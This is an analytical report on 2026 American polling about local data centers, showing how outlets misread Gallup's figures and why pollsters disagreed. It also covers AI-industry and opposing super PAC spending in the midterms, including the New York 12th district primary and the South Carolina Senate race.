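Fortune and The Verge both presented Gallup's results as a preference for living near a nuclear plant over a data center. In *Gallup Poll*, the conservative site The Western Journal wrote that the poll had in effect asked Americans whether they would rather risk a "Chernobyl-style catastrophe" or live near Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, and that they overwhelmingly chose the former. It also described the single survey as two polls. The hardware site HotHardware later wrote that "strikingly large majorities" said they would rather live next to a nuclear plant.

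Gallup's results don't show such a majority. Since 53% opposed a nuclear plant, at most 47% could have opposed a data center without also opposing the plant. Some people who opposed both may have disliked the data center more, and a majority might well have picked the nuclear plant if Gallup had made them choose. But Gallup asked about each separately, so we can't tell from its results.

FeedBagel's *Gallup poll*, an automated summary that credited The Verge, reported Gallup's 1,000 phone interviews from March and 2,054 web responses from April as one survey of more than 3,000 adults. TokenFeed, another aggregator, gave the same total. Bonifield had mentioned both samples in a single sentence, and a person or program had evidently added them together.

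The combined total of 3,054 respondents makes the 71% look more precise than it is. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of less than 2 points, while Gallup's was 4 points. The 71% comes from the March respondents alone, so adding the April respondents, who explained their views, does not make it more accurate.

Tom's Hardware's *70% of Americans oppose data centers near their homes* called Gallup's result "a massive jump" from the 47% who had objected in late 2025, and HotHardware reported the same increase. The 47% came from a different pollster, and Gallup had no earlier figure. Both outlets were following a Washington Post article, and neither named the other pollster.

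Pollsters word their questions differently, offer different answer choices and reach people in different ways, so their results can differ widely even when opinion has not changed. Annenberg's 49% and Gallup's 71% came from surveys that ended in the same month, yet they are 22 points apart, almost as large a gap as the jump that Tom's Hardware reported.

Pollsters who repeated their own questions found that opposition rose over the year. Pluribus News, which covers state politics, reported this carefully. It took the trend entirely from Embold's polls for Heatmap and mentioned Gallup separately as further evidence that data centers were unpopular. The two sources were easy to confuse because the Embold poll it was reporting also found 71% opposed.

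Pluribus News correctly described Gallup's poll as "released in May." Most reports simply called it new, although the last interview had taken place eight weeks before its release. Readers who assumed the interviews were also from May might have thought the poll measured the public's reaction to the veto in Maine or the moratorium bill in Congress, both of which came after the interviews. Keeping still called the poll "recent" in August, though it was too old to reflect the summer's campaigning.

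A week after the election, the progressive media organization More Perfect Union published an account of the results, *The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026). It correctly dated the poll to March and said that 72% of respondents had cited environmental or quality-of-life concerns. It also said that 70% of Americans "disapprove" of data centers, leaving out Gallup's qualifier "in your area."

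The 72% does not appear in Gallup's article. It seems to be the sum of the 50% of opponents who mentioned resources and the 22% who mentioned quality of life. Some people mentioned both, so the sum counts them twice. The share who mentioned at least one was between 50% and 72% of opponents, or roughly 36% to 51% of all adults.

Replacing local opposition with general disapproval matters more, because Slade and colleagues were explaining state and national elections. Many Americans did have doubts about data centers in general, but Gallup's 71% also includes people who would accept one outside their own area. Stopping construction everywhere goes further than what those people told Gallup they wanted. Slade and colleagues counted at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who had run on a federal moratorium. If 70% of Americans disapproved of data centers everywhere, a moratorium would be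 an obvious response to public opinion, and it would be easy to believe that it had helped those candidates.

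## Other polls on data centers before the election

Gallup and the Annenberg Public Policy Center both polled Americans about data centers during the same weeks of March 2026. Gallup found that 71% opposed having one in their area, and Annenberg found that 49% did. Given the two margins of error, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 5 points, so differences in the pollsters' methods must have caused much of the 22-point gap.

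### Why Annenberg and Gallup disagreed

The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether people would oppose or support "the construction of new data centers in your area." Unlike Gallup, it offered a neutral answer, "neither." *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the topline for both of Annenberg's surveys, shows that in the spring 31% were strongly opposed, 18% somewhat opposed, 15% somewhat supportive and 7% strongly supportive, while 30% chose "neither."

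If the 30% who gave Annenberg a neutral answer had been forced to choose and had split in the same proportions as everyone else, Annenberg would have found about 70% opposed, almost the same as Gallup. But it would still have found only 31% strongly opposed, against Gallup's 48%, because people with strong feelings have little reason to pick a neutral answer. The neutral option can explain the gap in total opposition, but something else probably explains why more of Gallup's opponents chose "strongly" over "somewhat."

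Gallup may have found more strong opposition than Annenberg because it polled by telephone. People who hear a list read aloud tend to favor the last item, and the last answer in Gallup's question was "strongly oppose." Most of Annenberg's respondents answered online, where they could see all the answers at once. This would also explain why both pollsters found 7% strongly in favor. If people on the phone preferred extreme answers in general, Gallup should have found more strong supporters too.

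Gallup's question mentioned AI and Annenberg's did not. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) describes a test of whether mentioning AI changes the answers, conducted among 2,702 registered voters in April. One version of the question named AI as an example of the technologies data centers power, and the other mentioned only storing and processing data. Opposition to building data centers nationally was 55% when the question mentioned AI and 51% when it did not, but the answers about voters' own areas hardly differed. Gallup described AI as the data center's purpose, so mentioning it may have had more effect in that poll, though probably not enough to explain much of a 22-point gap.

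Annenberg surveyed only citizens, while Gallup surveyed all adults. Noncitizens are less than a tenth of adults, so including them would have raised Annenberg's figure by at most about 5 points, even if all of them were opposed. Annenberg also used a standing panel, and people who agree to take surveys regularly may differ from people who answer a call from a stranger. Gallup's interview was largely about the environment and Annenberg's was about AI and politics, which could have led people to think about data centers differently.

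The published results cannot show how much the telephone, the panel and the earlier questions each affected the answers, because the polls differed in all three. To measure the effect of the neutral answer, a pollster would have to offer it to a random half of one sample. Neither Gallup nor Annenberg published such a test.

The choice between the two figures mattered to candidates. In Annenberg's spring survey, 39% of Republicans were opposed, 28% were supportive and 33% were neutral, so a Republican candidate might have thought the issue was still open. Gallup's figure of 63% made it look much riskier. Annenberg's lower figure is the better guide to how many people might base their vote on data centers, because voters who have not taken a side are unlikely to do so.

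### How opinion changed over the year

In December 2025 Change Research found 52% opposed to data centers in their local area, while Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found 32% opposed. Because results differ this much between pollsters, measuring how far opinion moved requires comparing polls from the same pollster.

Annenberg has the best evidence of a change because it reinterviewed most of the same people. Of the 1,320 citizens it surveyed between June 16 and July 19, 1,241 had also answered in the spring. Opposition rose from 49% to 61% in the full samples. It rose by 12.5 points among the people interviewed twice, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the rise did not come from a different mix of respondents. Strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%. Opposition also rose from 39% to 54% among Republicans and from 41% to 57% among people 65 and older.

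A change to the questionnaire may have exaggerated the rise. Annenberg also asked how AI would affect various parts of life, but the list was different in spring and summer. The spring list included medical research, where most people expected AI to help. The summer list included jobs, privacy and children's safety, and more people expected harm than good on every item. If respondents went through the list before the data center question, which seems likely from the numbering, the summer version could have made them more pessimistic. The effect was probably small, because opinion on regulating AI barely changed, and that question also comes after the list in the numbering.

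The news site Heatmap has tracked opinion for longer, through surveys of registered voters by Embold Research, which texts people a link to an online questionnaire. Pluribus News reported that in August 2025, 42% opposed a data center near where they lived and 43% supported one. By late May 2026, 71% were opposed. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) puts opposition at three-quarters for August 8 to 13, with more than six in ten strongly opposed. Most of the rise therefore came before the summer campaign.

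Change Research found a similar pattern, with local opposition at 26% in March 2025, 52% that December and 65% in April 2026. Embold is Change Research's nonpartisan arm, so the two series are not fully independent. Navigator's series is independent of both. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that Navigator's figure for local opposition rose from 32% in December to 58% in September, by which time majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans were opposed.

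Pew asked about the effects of data centers rather than their construction. Kennedy (2026), in *More Americans now say data centers are negative for the environment*, compared Pew's January survey with one from July 20 to August 9. The share who thought data centers were mostly bad for the quality of life nearby rose from 30% to 49%, the largest change of the five Kennedy lists. The share rose from 39% to 54% for the environment, from 38% to 50% for home energy costs, and from 15% to 24% even for local jobs, the industry's best argument. The January survey had 8,512 respondents, according to the topline from Pew Research Center (2026), so sampling error is a minor concern.

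The Politico Poll also found that support fell sharply between January and July, especially among Democrats, according to *The opposition to data centers* (2026), slides from Public First, the firm that conducts the poll. Opinion changed less in The Economist's polls. YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) reports that 51% also thought new data centers were bad for the country in the poll from the end of August. An earlier poll had found that 60% opposed local construction and 48% thought new data centers were bad for the country. Differences of that size could be partly due to chance. The AP-NORC poll in PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) found more concern about AI's effect on the environment than a year earlier.

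| Pollster | Interviews | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Feb. 17–Mar. 20 and June 16–July 19, 2026 | 1,330, then 1,320 adult citizens | New data centers in your area, with "neither" as an answer | 49%, then 61% opposed |
| Heatmap and Embold | Aug. 2025, May 15–28 and Aug. 8–13, 2026 | Registered voters, 4,118 in May and 2,045 in August 2026 | A data center near where you live | 42%, 71%, then 75% opposed |
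| Change Research | March 2025, Dec. 5–10, 2025, and April 3–7, 2026 | Registered voters, 1,520 in December and 2,702 in April | Data centers in your local area | 26%, 52%, then 65% opposed |
| Navigator, from Boudreau | Dec. 2025 and a survey published Sept. 17, 2026 | Americans nationwide | A data center in your local community | 32%, then 58% opposed |
| University of Virginia | June 2026 or later | More than 3,200 adults | A new data center in your local area to support AI | 65% opposed |
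| YouGov | Aug. 28–31, 2026 | Americans nationwide | Data center construction in your community | Nearly two-thirds opposed |
| Pew Research Center | Jan. 20–26 and July 20–Aug. 9, 2026 | 8,512, then 10,548 adults | Effect of data centers on the environment | 39%, then 54% "mostly bad" |
| AP-NORC, from PBS News | Published Sept. 16, 2026 | Americans nationwide | Concern about AI's effect on the environment | Higher than a year earlier |

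State polls are even harder to compare. Pluribus News collected several in June, with opposition at 47% in California and Georgia, 51% in South Dakota and 72% in Maine. In Ohio, Emerson College found 55% opposed in April and Fox News found 65% soon afterward. Emerson asked about data centers near voters and Fox asked about data centers built to support AI, so the 10-point difference may not show a rise in opposition.

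### How distance changes the answer

Six days before the election, Stockton University released a poll that asked New Jersey voters about data centers in the country, in their state and in their own town. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports that 40% of these voters opposed data centers nationally and 40% favored them, while 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town.

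At least 25% of voters, the difference between the local and national figures, opposed a data center in their own town but did not oppose data centers nationally. They made up at least 38% of those who opposed a local data center. Some may have supported building data centers elsewhere, and others may have had no opinion on the national question, since 20% of all voters took neither side.

The relevant distance from a data center depends on the office up for election. Opposition was 65% for the kind of decision a town council makes, 52% for the kind a governor makes and 40% for the kind Congress makes. A candidate for Congress in New Jersey who relied on a poll about people's own towns would have thought the issue far more one-sided than it was.

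New Jersey residents were more negative in the Rutgers-Eagleton Poll's *More Than Half of New Jerseyans Say Data Center Costs Outweigh the* (2026), a survey of 1,004 adults in late September. Seventy-two percent opposed a data center in their own town, 64% in a neighboring county and 62% in the state generally. Strong opposition fell more, from 54% for their own town to 39% for the state.

In an April poll of voters nationwide by Change Research, 53% opposed data centers nationally, 65% opposed them locally, and 73% or 74% opposed them on property near their homes. When it asked the same questions in March 2025, the figures were 14%, 26% and 40%. National opposition almost quadrupled, but the gap between national and local opposition was 12 points both times. Most of the growth was therefore in opposition to data centers anywhere, rather than "not in my backyard" opposition.

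Subtracting each poll's gap from Gallup's 71% gives a rough guess at what Gallup would have found if it had asked about the whole country. Change Research's gap of 12 points would put opposition at 59% of adults, and Stockton's gap of 25 points would put it at 46%. Gallup's result is therefore compatible with either a majority or a minority opposing data centers in general.

*Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), a February survey by Blue Rose Research and Climate Power, found that 52% of respondents would not support building data centers near areas where people live, and another 8% objected only to one in their own community. By that measure, about one in eight opponents of a local data center objected only to having it in their own community. But some of the 52% might still have supported a data center far from where people live. Climate Power is an advocacy group that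 wants data centers to run on wind and solar power, so it had an interest in the result.

### Most opponents did not know of a data center near home

In May the consulting firm Milltown Partners surveyed 6,872 registered voters and found that only 8% of those who opposed a data center near their home knew of one already there. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* took this to mean that few opponents lived near one. But people can live near a data center without knowing it, especially since 87% of existing ones are in urban areas, where a windowless building attracts little notice. Opponents may also know of none nearby because the one they are fighting hasn't been built yet.

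The 8% suggests that most opponents had no experience of a data center and were reacting to what they expected of one. They could have formed their expectations from news reports, friends in other towns or campaign advertisements. Someone who has read about the dry wells in Newton County has some reason to worry about a data center that draws on the same kind of supply. But expectations like these may change more easily than opinions based on years of living next door.

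Pew found in April that living near an existing or planned data center had little effect on people's views of data centers. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* reports that most Americans in a June poll felt they did not know a lot about data centers, and that this contributed to their unease. But people who felt better informed did not tend to favor them either, so an information campaign by the industry might not change many minds.

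There is reason to be careful with Milltown's results, including the 8%. Its poll found that 38% would support a data center near their home and 34% would oppose one, whereas Heatmap found 71% opposed in a survey that overlapped with Milltown's by several days. Neutral answers cannot explain this gap, because among people who took a side, 47% were opposed in Milltown's poll and 77% in Heatmap's. Both firms surveyed registered voters online. Milltown recruited from online panels and interviewed extra voters in five states with current projects, and it also advises AI labs and technology startups, but none of this establishes why its result was so different.

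### Judging the building or the AI industry

The University of Virginia also ran a randomized experiment comparing data centers with warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the university's National Security Institute, concludes that people weighed the pros and cons of the other facilities but treated a data center as a chance to judge the AI industry. Discussing his firm's August survey in ITIF's *Data centers are Americans' least favored form of development* (2026), Seb Wride of Public First similarly attributes the growth in opposition partly to rising concern about AI in general.

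Annenberg's results suggest that distrust of AI is a weak explanation for the rise in opposition to data centers in 2026. Opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points, while the share of people who expected AI to harm the country went from 42% to 39%, which is not a significant change. Opposition was also almost the same among people who never used AI (64%) and people who used it heavily (60%), although non-users were far more pessimistic about the technology. Distrust of AI may still help explain why data centers are less welcome than warehouses.

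Higher electricity bills may explain more of the opposition. Few of Gallup's respondents brought up bills unprompted, but the subject ranked highest when pollsters named it. In a December Change Research poll, 65% of voters were very concerned about the effect of data centers' electricity use on energy prices, compared with 55% for the reliability of the grid and 51% for water, land and other local resources. When Navigator offered a list of possible problems, 44% chose energy use and higher utility costs, and 38% chose water. In Heatmap's May poll, more than half of voters held data centers largely responsible for rising electricity prices. A list can remind people of worries they would otherwise have forgotten, so these results probably overstate how often people had bills in mind.

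### Support for a moratorium

Milltown found that 49% of voters supported a moratorium on new data centers, 16% opposed one, 27% neither supported nor opposed one, and 8% did not know. At least 15% of voters supported a moratorium without opposing a data center near their home. Axios suggested that these voters wanted a pause to settle questions about costs and water.

Heatmap's May poll found majority support for a nationwide halt.

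| | Support a national halt | Oppose it | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 66% | 19% | 15% |
| Independents | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| Republicans | 55% | 28% | 17% |

Total support for a national halt must have been between 55% and 66%, somewhat below the 71% who opposed a data center near them. Some local opponents therefore did not want a national halt, but they were a small part of the electorate. Support was almost 10 points higher among rural voters than among others. The Republican figure is the most surprising, because the best-known proposal for a halt came from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Respondents who supported a halt did not necessarily support every condition in their bill.

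The share who were unsure depended heavily on the question. In Stockton University's *AI and Data Centers*, a survey of 642 New Jersey residents, 56% supported a ban in their own town, 22% opposed it and 21% were not sure. Fairleigh Dickinson University asked New Jersey voters about a moratorium that would last until the state had built more power plants. E&E News' *Most NJ voters want temporary halt to building data centers, poll finds* reports that 65% were in favor and 32% were opposed, leaving 3% undecided.

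Fairleigh Dickinson's question gave voters a reason for the moratorium and a condition for ending it, which probably made it easier to support. The International Union of Operating Engineers, which sponsored the poll, might benefit from new power plants because its members work in construction. Stockton asked about a ban with no stated end. A fifth of its respondents were unsure, so either side could still gain support, but opponents of the ban would have needed nearly all of the unsure respondents to reach a majority, even if they also won over some of the ban's supporters.

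## Andreessen Horowitz and the spending for pro-AI candidates

In May, Semafor repeated a New York Times finding that Andreessen Horowitz was the largest donor of the midterms so far. The firm invests in technology startups, and its two founders were the biggest backers of a new network of super PACs for pro-AI candidates. The finding was accurate at the time but out of date by November. Less than half of the money the firm had given was for AI.

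### What the largest donor gave, and to whom

Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor* reported that the Times counted $115.5 million in donations from Andreessen Horowitz. According to Latin Times, the sum combined disclosed federal contributions from the firm and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Together they gave more than the financier George Soros ($102.9 million), Elon Musk ($85 million) and the investor Jeff Yass ($81.8 million). Soros would almost certainly have come first if the Times had listed the firm and each founder separately.

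By late October Musk was far ahead. An analysis by the news agency AFP, published in Hürriyet Daily News as *Tech titans, crypto moguls dominate US midterm money race*, counted contributions up to October 21, 13 days before the election. Like the Times, it grouped business partners and spouses together. Musk had given more than $365 million, $278 million of it since July 1. Andreessen and Horowitz had given just over $113 million, slightly less than the Times' total from May, so they had probably given very little in between. The Republican nonprofit One Nation ($138 million) and the couple Elizabeth and Richard Uihlein ($135 million) had also passed them, leaving them fourth among the donors whose totals AFP listed.

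AFP also reported that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $50 million to the AI super PAC Leading the Future, $46.8 million to Fairshake, a super PAC for politicians friendly to cryptocurrency, and $12 million to Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc. The AI super PAC received about 44% of the total, so citing the whole sum as money for pro-AI candidates more than doubles the actual figure.

Nearly $97 million of the $113 million donated by Andreessen Horowitz's founders went to Leading the Future and Fairshake, which both support candidates of either party. A Salon commentary, *Data center backlash is panicking tech oligarchs ahead of midterms* (2026), nevertheless stated that the founders' donations went mostly to Republicans. That description fits Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna somewhat better, since by Salon's count half of their $50 million went to MAGA Inc.

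### How Leading the Future works

*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future started in August 2025 with around $100 million. Much of that must have been pledges, because the group and its affiliates had raised only $50.8 million by the end of the year. Andreessen and Horowitz had each given $12.5 million by then, according to federal filings cited in Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). They gave another $25 million between them by April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026). The Brockmans gave $25 million, bringing the total from these four people to $75 million.

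The founders of Leading the Future copied Fairshake, which had shown in 2024 how a single industry could frighten politicians. Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter, who lost a Senate primary in California, and helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto skeptic. Fortune (2025) reported that Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's leaders, was also a spokesman for Fairshake. The method is to raise a very large fund, attack a few opponents and support allies in both parties. The size of the fund matters as well as the spending, because a legislator who has watched a colleague lose to such a campaign may drop a bill before any money is spent against it.

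Leading the Future supports Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission. The network also includes Build American AI, a dark money group that runs issue campaigns. In late summer 2026, that group announced another super PAC, Building the Future, for state and federal candidates. A conservative ally, Alliance for a Better Future, backs Republicans.

The network mainly wants a single national set of AI rules that would override state laws, an approach known as preemption. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the argument of preemption's supporters that 50 different sets of rules would slow development and give China an advantage. The Senate had already removed a preemption provision from a bill when Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 calling for a federal framework. The effect of preemption would depend on the federal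 rules that came with it. A strict national law could be tougher than most state laws, but Leading the Future wants a light one.

### The groups on the other side

A network called Public First (not the polling firm of the same name) formed a few months later to counter Leading the Future. It wants binding safety rules for the companies that build the most advanced AI. It has one arm for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans.

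Much of Public First's support comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and competes with OpenAI. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide by the head of the Higher Ground Institute, reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. Describing Public First's campaign ads as Anthropic's is therefore imprecise, though a gift for policy work can free other donors' money for campaigns.

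Other groups also spent against the industry's candidates. You Can Push Back received money from Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the crypto company Ripple, and Dream NYC received money from employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street. Guardrails Alliance got its money from AI workers and from unions of teachers and professors. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which was led by two Democratic operatives, both aimed to make the AI industry's support a liability for candidates.

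Gage put total spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million as of November 6, using a tracker run by the news outlet Transformer. Industry groups accounted for $27.9 million and their critics for $44.4 million. The industry figure is probably too low. In early September, *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026) already reported more than $28 million from Leading the Future alone, and Stan reports that the network spent about $10 million in the general election. Even if those two amounts are added together, for about $38 million, the industry would still have spent less than its critics.

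People who had grown rich from AI were funding both sides, and the side that wanted more regulation probably spent more. This weakens the contrast between AI money and public opinion that Semafor suggested in May.

Much larger totals also circulated. Molly White, who tracks technology money in politics, counted $526.6 million in contributions from crypto and AI companies and their associates. In her database, *Tech Influence Watch*, she warns readers not to add such contributions to what super PACs raise or spend, because that would count the same money more than once. Crypto and AI super PACs spent about $250 million on the elections, and AI super PACs alone spent $79 million by her count, across 68 House and Senate seats. The $79 million was about a fifth of what campaigns of all kinds spent on television ads that mentioned data centers.

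Both networks had promised to spend more. In *Powerful AI Super PACs Are Dueling Over the Midterms*, Goddard (2026) quoted a late-May New York Times report that the rivals had spent nearly $24 million and that over $100 million more was coming. All the AI groups together spent far less than that. Leading the Future still had more than $20 million in the bank after the election.

### The primary in New York's 12th district

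The two networks' biggest fight was over a Democratic primary in Manhattan whose winner was nearly certain to go to Congress. Alex Bores, a member of the state assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act, one of the first major state bills on AI safety, and had opposed the industry's effort to weaken it. Leading the Future wanted to discourage legislators like him. By April 9 the industry had spent more than $2.4 million to defeat him, according to Sludge's *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (2026).

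Stan reports that by the June primary, Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores and Public First had spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge counted $21.3 million for the two networks together, about $2 million less than the sum of Stan's figures, perhaps because Stan's figure for Public First includes allied groups. By Sledge's count, the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries across the country, 42% of it on this contest.

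Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future wanted to keep Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, out of Congress, and he lost, but the winner did not favor its agenda either. The result is also poor evidence for the power of campaign money, because Bores's side spent nearly twice as much and lost, and he might have lost even if neither network had taken part.

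Its effect on other legislators is harder to judge. A state lawmaker with an AI bill could see that the industry would spend $8 million against the author of such a bill, but also that a rival network would spend more to defend the author. Fairshake's targets in 2024 could not count on that support. The two networks were fighting over rules for AI companies, not data centers.

After June both networks became much more cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending for the cycle had gone to contested general election races. Observers who spoke to Sledge attributed the caution to public anger. One of them, Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen, thought the companies had underestimated how much people despised the data center buildout.

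That explanation is plausible, but Fairshake had also put much of its money into safe seats in 2024, before data centers were a national issue. Many of the Republicans the industry might have helped were facing a bad year for their party. A cautious donor had reason to avoid close races even if voters had no opinion of AI.

### South Carolina and "Data Center Darline"

The industry spent more on the Senate race in South Carolina, which Trump had won by almost 18 points, than on any other competitive general election. Lindsey Graham, who had represented the state in the Senate for more than two decades, died on July 11, 2026. Two days later Governor Henry McMaster appointed Graham's sister Darline to the seat (*Gov. McMaster Appoints Darline Graham to the U.S. Senate*, 2026). She was the first woman to represent the state in the Senate. She had worked as a vocational rehabilitation counselor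 and had been commissioner of the state's Commission for the Blind since 2019, but had never run for office.

Her official U.S. Senate biography spells her first name "Darline." Some outlets added the surname Nordone, and Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) once called her "Darlene." Another Newsweek article, *Annie Andrews Beats Darline Graham, Delivering South Carolina Shock* (Silverman and Frank, 2026), made a more serious error by crediting Trump with appointing her. Governor McMaster appointed her, and Trump praised the choice and urged her to run for a full term.

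To keep the seat, Graham had to win a ten-candidate special primary and then an August 25 runoff against Representative Ralph Norman. Trump endorsed her before she officially entered the race. MAGA Inc. spent nearly $830,000 on calls and text messages for her the day before the runoff, according to ABC11's *Darline Graham wins South Carolina GOP nomination to replace her late brother* (2026). She was leading with about 52.5% when the Associated Press called the race, as Lee (2026) reported in *Darline Graham Nordone Wins Runoff in South Carolina’s Special GOP Senate Primary*. Norman, a conservative Republican, complained that night about the outside money behind her, and was the first politician to object to it.

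Her Democratic opponent was Annie Andrews, a pediatrician. Andrews's campaign set up a website, *Data Center Darline* (2026), which quoted Graham as saying in a Republican debate, "We have to have data centers," and "I just said I'm for data centers." The website noted that a pro-AI super PAC had spent more than $1.1 million to support Graham, and named Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz as the PAC's donors. It also described local disputes, including one over a $2.8 billion data center in Spartanburg, where neighbors had gone to court because they felt shut out of the decision.

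The website thus connected Graham's own words with the industry's money and with a building that voters could go and see. It also made the doubtful claim that one of Graham's first acts as a senator was to support a bill with nearly $70 billion in tax breaks for data centers. Its linked source for the tax breaks is about the "Big Beautiful Bill," which Trump signed in July 2025, a year before Graham joined the Senate. If that was the bill Andrews meant, Graham had no vote on it.

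Estimates of the AI money behind Graham vary a good deal.

| Source | AI spending for Graham |
|---|---|
| Andrews's website, late September | More than $1.1 million |
| Gage, from federal records | $3.2 million |
| White, runoff and general election | Nearly $4.1 million |
| Newsweek | $4.5 million |
| Stan | $4.8 million |

White's figure comes from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). The website's total is lower mainly because it is older. The other totals probably differ because their sources counted different affiliates and used records from different dates. Leading the Future's affiliates spent the $4.5 million on their own efforts to elect Graham, although Newsweek described it as money she received.

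Andrews won, in one of the biggest upsets of the night. Her win doesn't by itself show that voters in a conservative state rejected a senator over data centers, although Newsweek came close to saying so when it wrote that the AI money "didn't help." Her main themes were access to health care, the cost of living and corruption, according to CBS News' *Annie Andrews wins South Carolina 2026 Senate election, flipping seat for Democrats* (2026). Her ads used data centers to illustrate those themes, presenting Graham as a puppet of Trump who cared more about data centers than about people's expenses.

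Graham also had weaknesses unrelated to AI. She was new to politics, and when a debate moderator asked whether the United States had a security interest in Taiwan, she replied that "national security is not my thing," though her brother had been best known for foreign policy. She had also aligned herself closely with Trump in a year when voters were turning against him.

Democrats also flipped a Senate seat in Kansas, another strongly Republican state, although AI groups had spent only $81,000 supporting the incumbent, Roger Marshall. A Democrat could evidently win such a state without a large AI donor to run against. This rough comparison makes it less likely that Graham lost because of the roughly $4 million spent supporting her. It cannot rule out an effect of data centers, because they were an issue in Kansas too.

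### Build American AI's campaign for data centers

Until late summer the industry's political groups had mostly promoted candidates. On August 31, the day Trump told communities to "let Data Reign," Build American AI announced a campaign to defend data centers through advertising, grassroots organizing and public education. Moore reported that the group told Axios it had $50 million in the bank, which is the amount it had available rather than what it spent on data centers.

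The campaign began in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. In Kansas, candidates for governor in both parties had been arguing over a moratorium. Amazon, Google and Meta had projects in Ohio, and OpenAI was planning a very large one there. Republicans worried that they could lose a Senate seat in the state over data centers. In Wisconsin, data centers were a recurring issue in the governor's race, and OpenAI was planning a $15 billion site in Port Washington.

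This campaign came closer to the question Gallup had asked than anything else the network did in 2026. A national AI law would not help a company that cannot get permission to build. The choice of states suggests the group was responding both to public opposition and to threats against particular projects. Its backers had a direct interest, since Brockman is president of the company with plans in two of the three states.

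The industry had tried advertising before. Since 2024 the Data Center Coalition, its largest trade association, had set up advocacy groups in eight states under names such as Virginia Connects and Texas Connects. Moore found that the groups' ads in five states had drawn nearly 54 million views on YouTube. That figure includes repeat showings to the same person and does not measure whether the ads changed anyone's mind. Local opposition rose sharply while the ads were running, though it might have risen faster without them.

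Some of the ads said that data centers across the country were paying their own energy costs. Mike Jacobs, an energy analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, disputed this. He told Moore that in most cases before regulators, developers' payments did not cover the new power plants that data centers need, and that some agreements spread the cost of transmission lines among all customers. In March, several companies had signed Trump's voluntary pledge to pay for both the power plants and the transmission lines.

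Build American AI announced the campaign only nine weeks before the election, when many voters had already formed an opinion and candidates of both parties were advertising against data centers. Its $50 million would have been a large sum in three states, but opponents can easily attack a dark money group for its secrecy.

### Counting wins and losses

After the election, several organizations published tallies of wins by AI-funded candidates that seem to contradict each other. The tallies differ mostly because the organizations made different choices about whether to include crypto money, whether to count safe seats, and whether to count a candidate who won the primary but lost in November as a win.

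| Tally | Whose money | Races counted | Result for the spenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake | Crypto | All 93 it entered, including primaries and safe seats | Won 86 |
| White on Fairshake | Crypto | Competitive races, including primaries | Won 10 of 18 |
| White, November 4 | Crypto and AI | 12 competitive general elections | Lost 9 |
| Gage on Leading the Future | AI industry | Competitive general elections | Lost 3 of 3 |
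| Gage on Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Critics of the AI industry | Candidates they opposed | All 11 lost |

The first two rows show how much safe seats affect a super PAC's success rate. Fairshake advertised a rate of about 92%. But White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it had won all 74 of the races in which its candidate was already the favorite, and only about half of those that either side could have won. A super PAC can raise its success rate by giving small sums to candidates who are going to win anyway.

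White's count of nine losses in twelve races is more informative, but most of the money on the losing side came from crypto. The AI and crypto industries spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races, including about $64 million of crypto money against Sherrod Brown in Ohio. The AI spending White lists for the nine losses adds up to about $7.1 million, less than a tenth of the total, and more than half of it supported Graham in South Carolina. AI groups also backed the losing side in the Senate races in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas and in a House race in Alabama.

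White's total also combines groups that opposed each other. The Alabama loss and one of the two clear wins belonged to Public First, which was not on the industry's side. That win was in Colorado's 8th district, where Public First spent $600,000 to oppose the Republican incumbent. The other clear win, in Nebraska's Senate race, belonged mainly to crypto groups. White's list therefore includes no clear win for pro-industry AI money in a competitive general election.

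Gage reaches the same result by counting only Leading the Future's races. The group backed Graham, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, and all three lost. White records that the network spent $509,000 on Buckhout in the Republican primary, which she won before losing in November, so a tally of primaries would count her as a success. Leading the Future also supported Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat who won in the 25th district. Gage lists him apart from the safe seats, so if his race was competitive, the group won one of its four competitive races.

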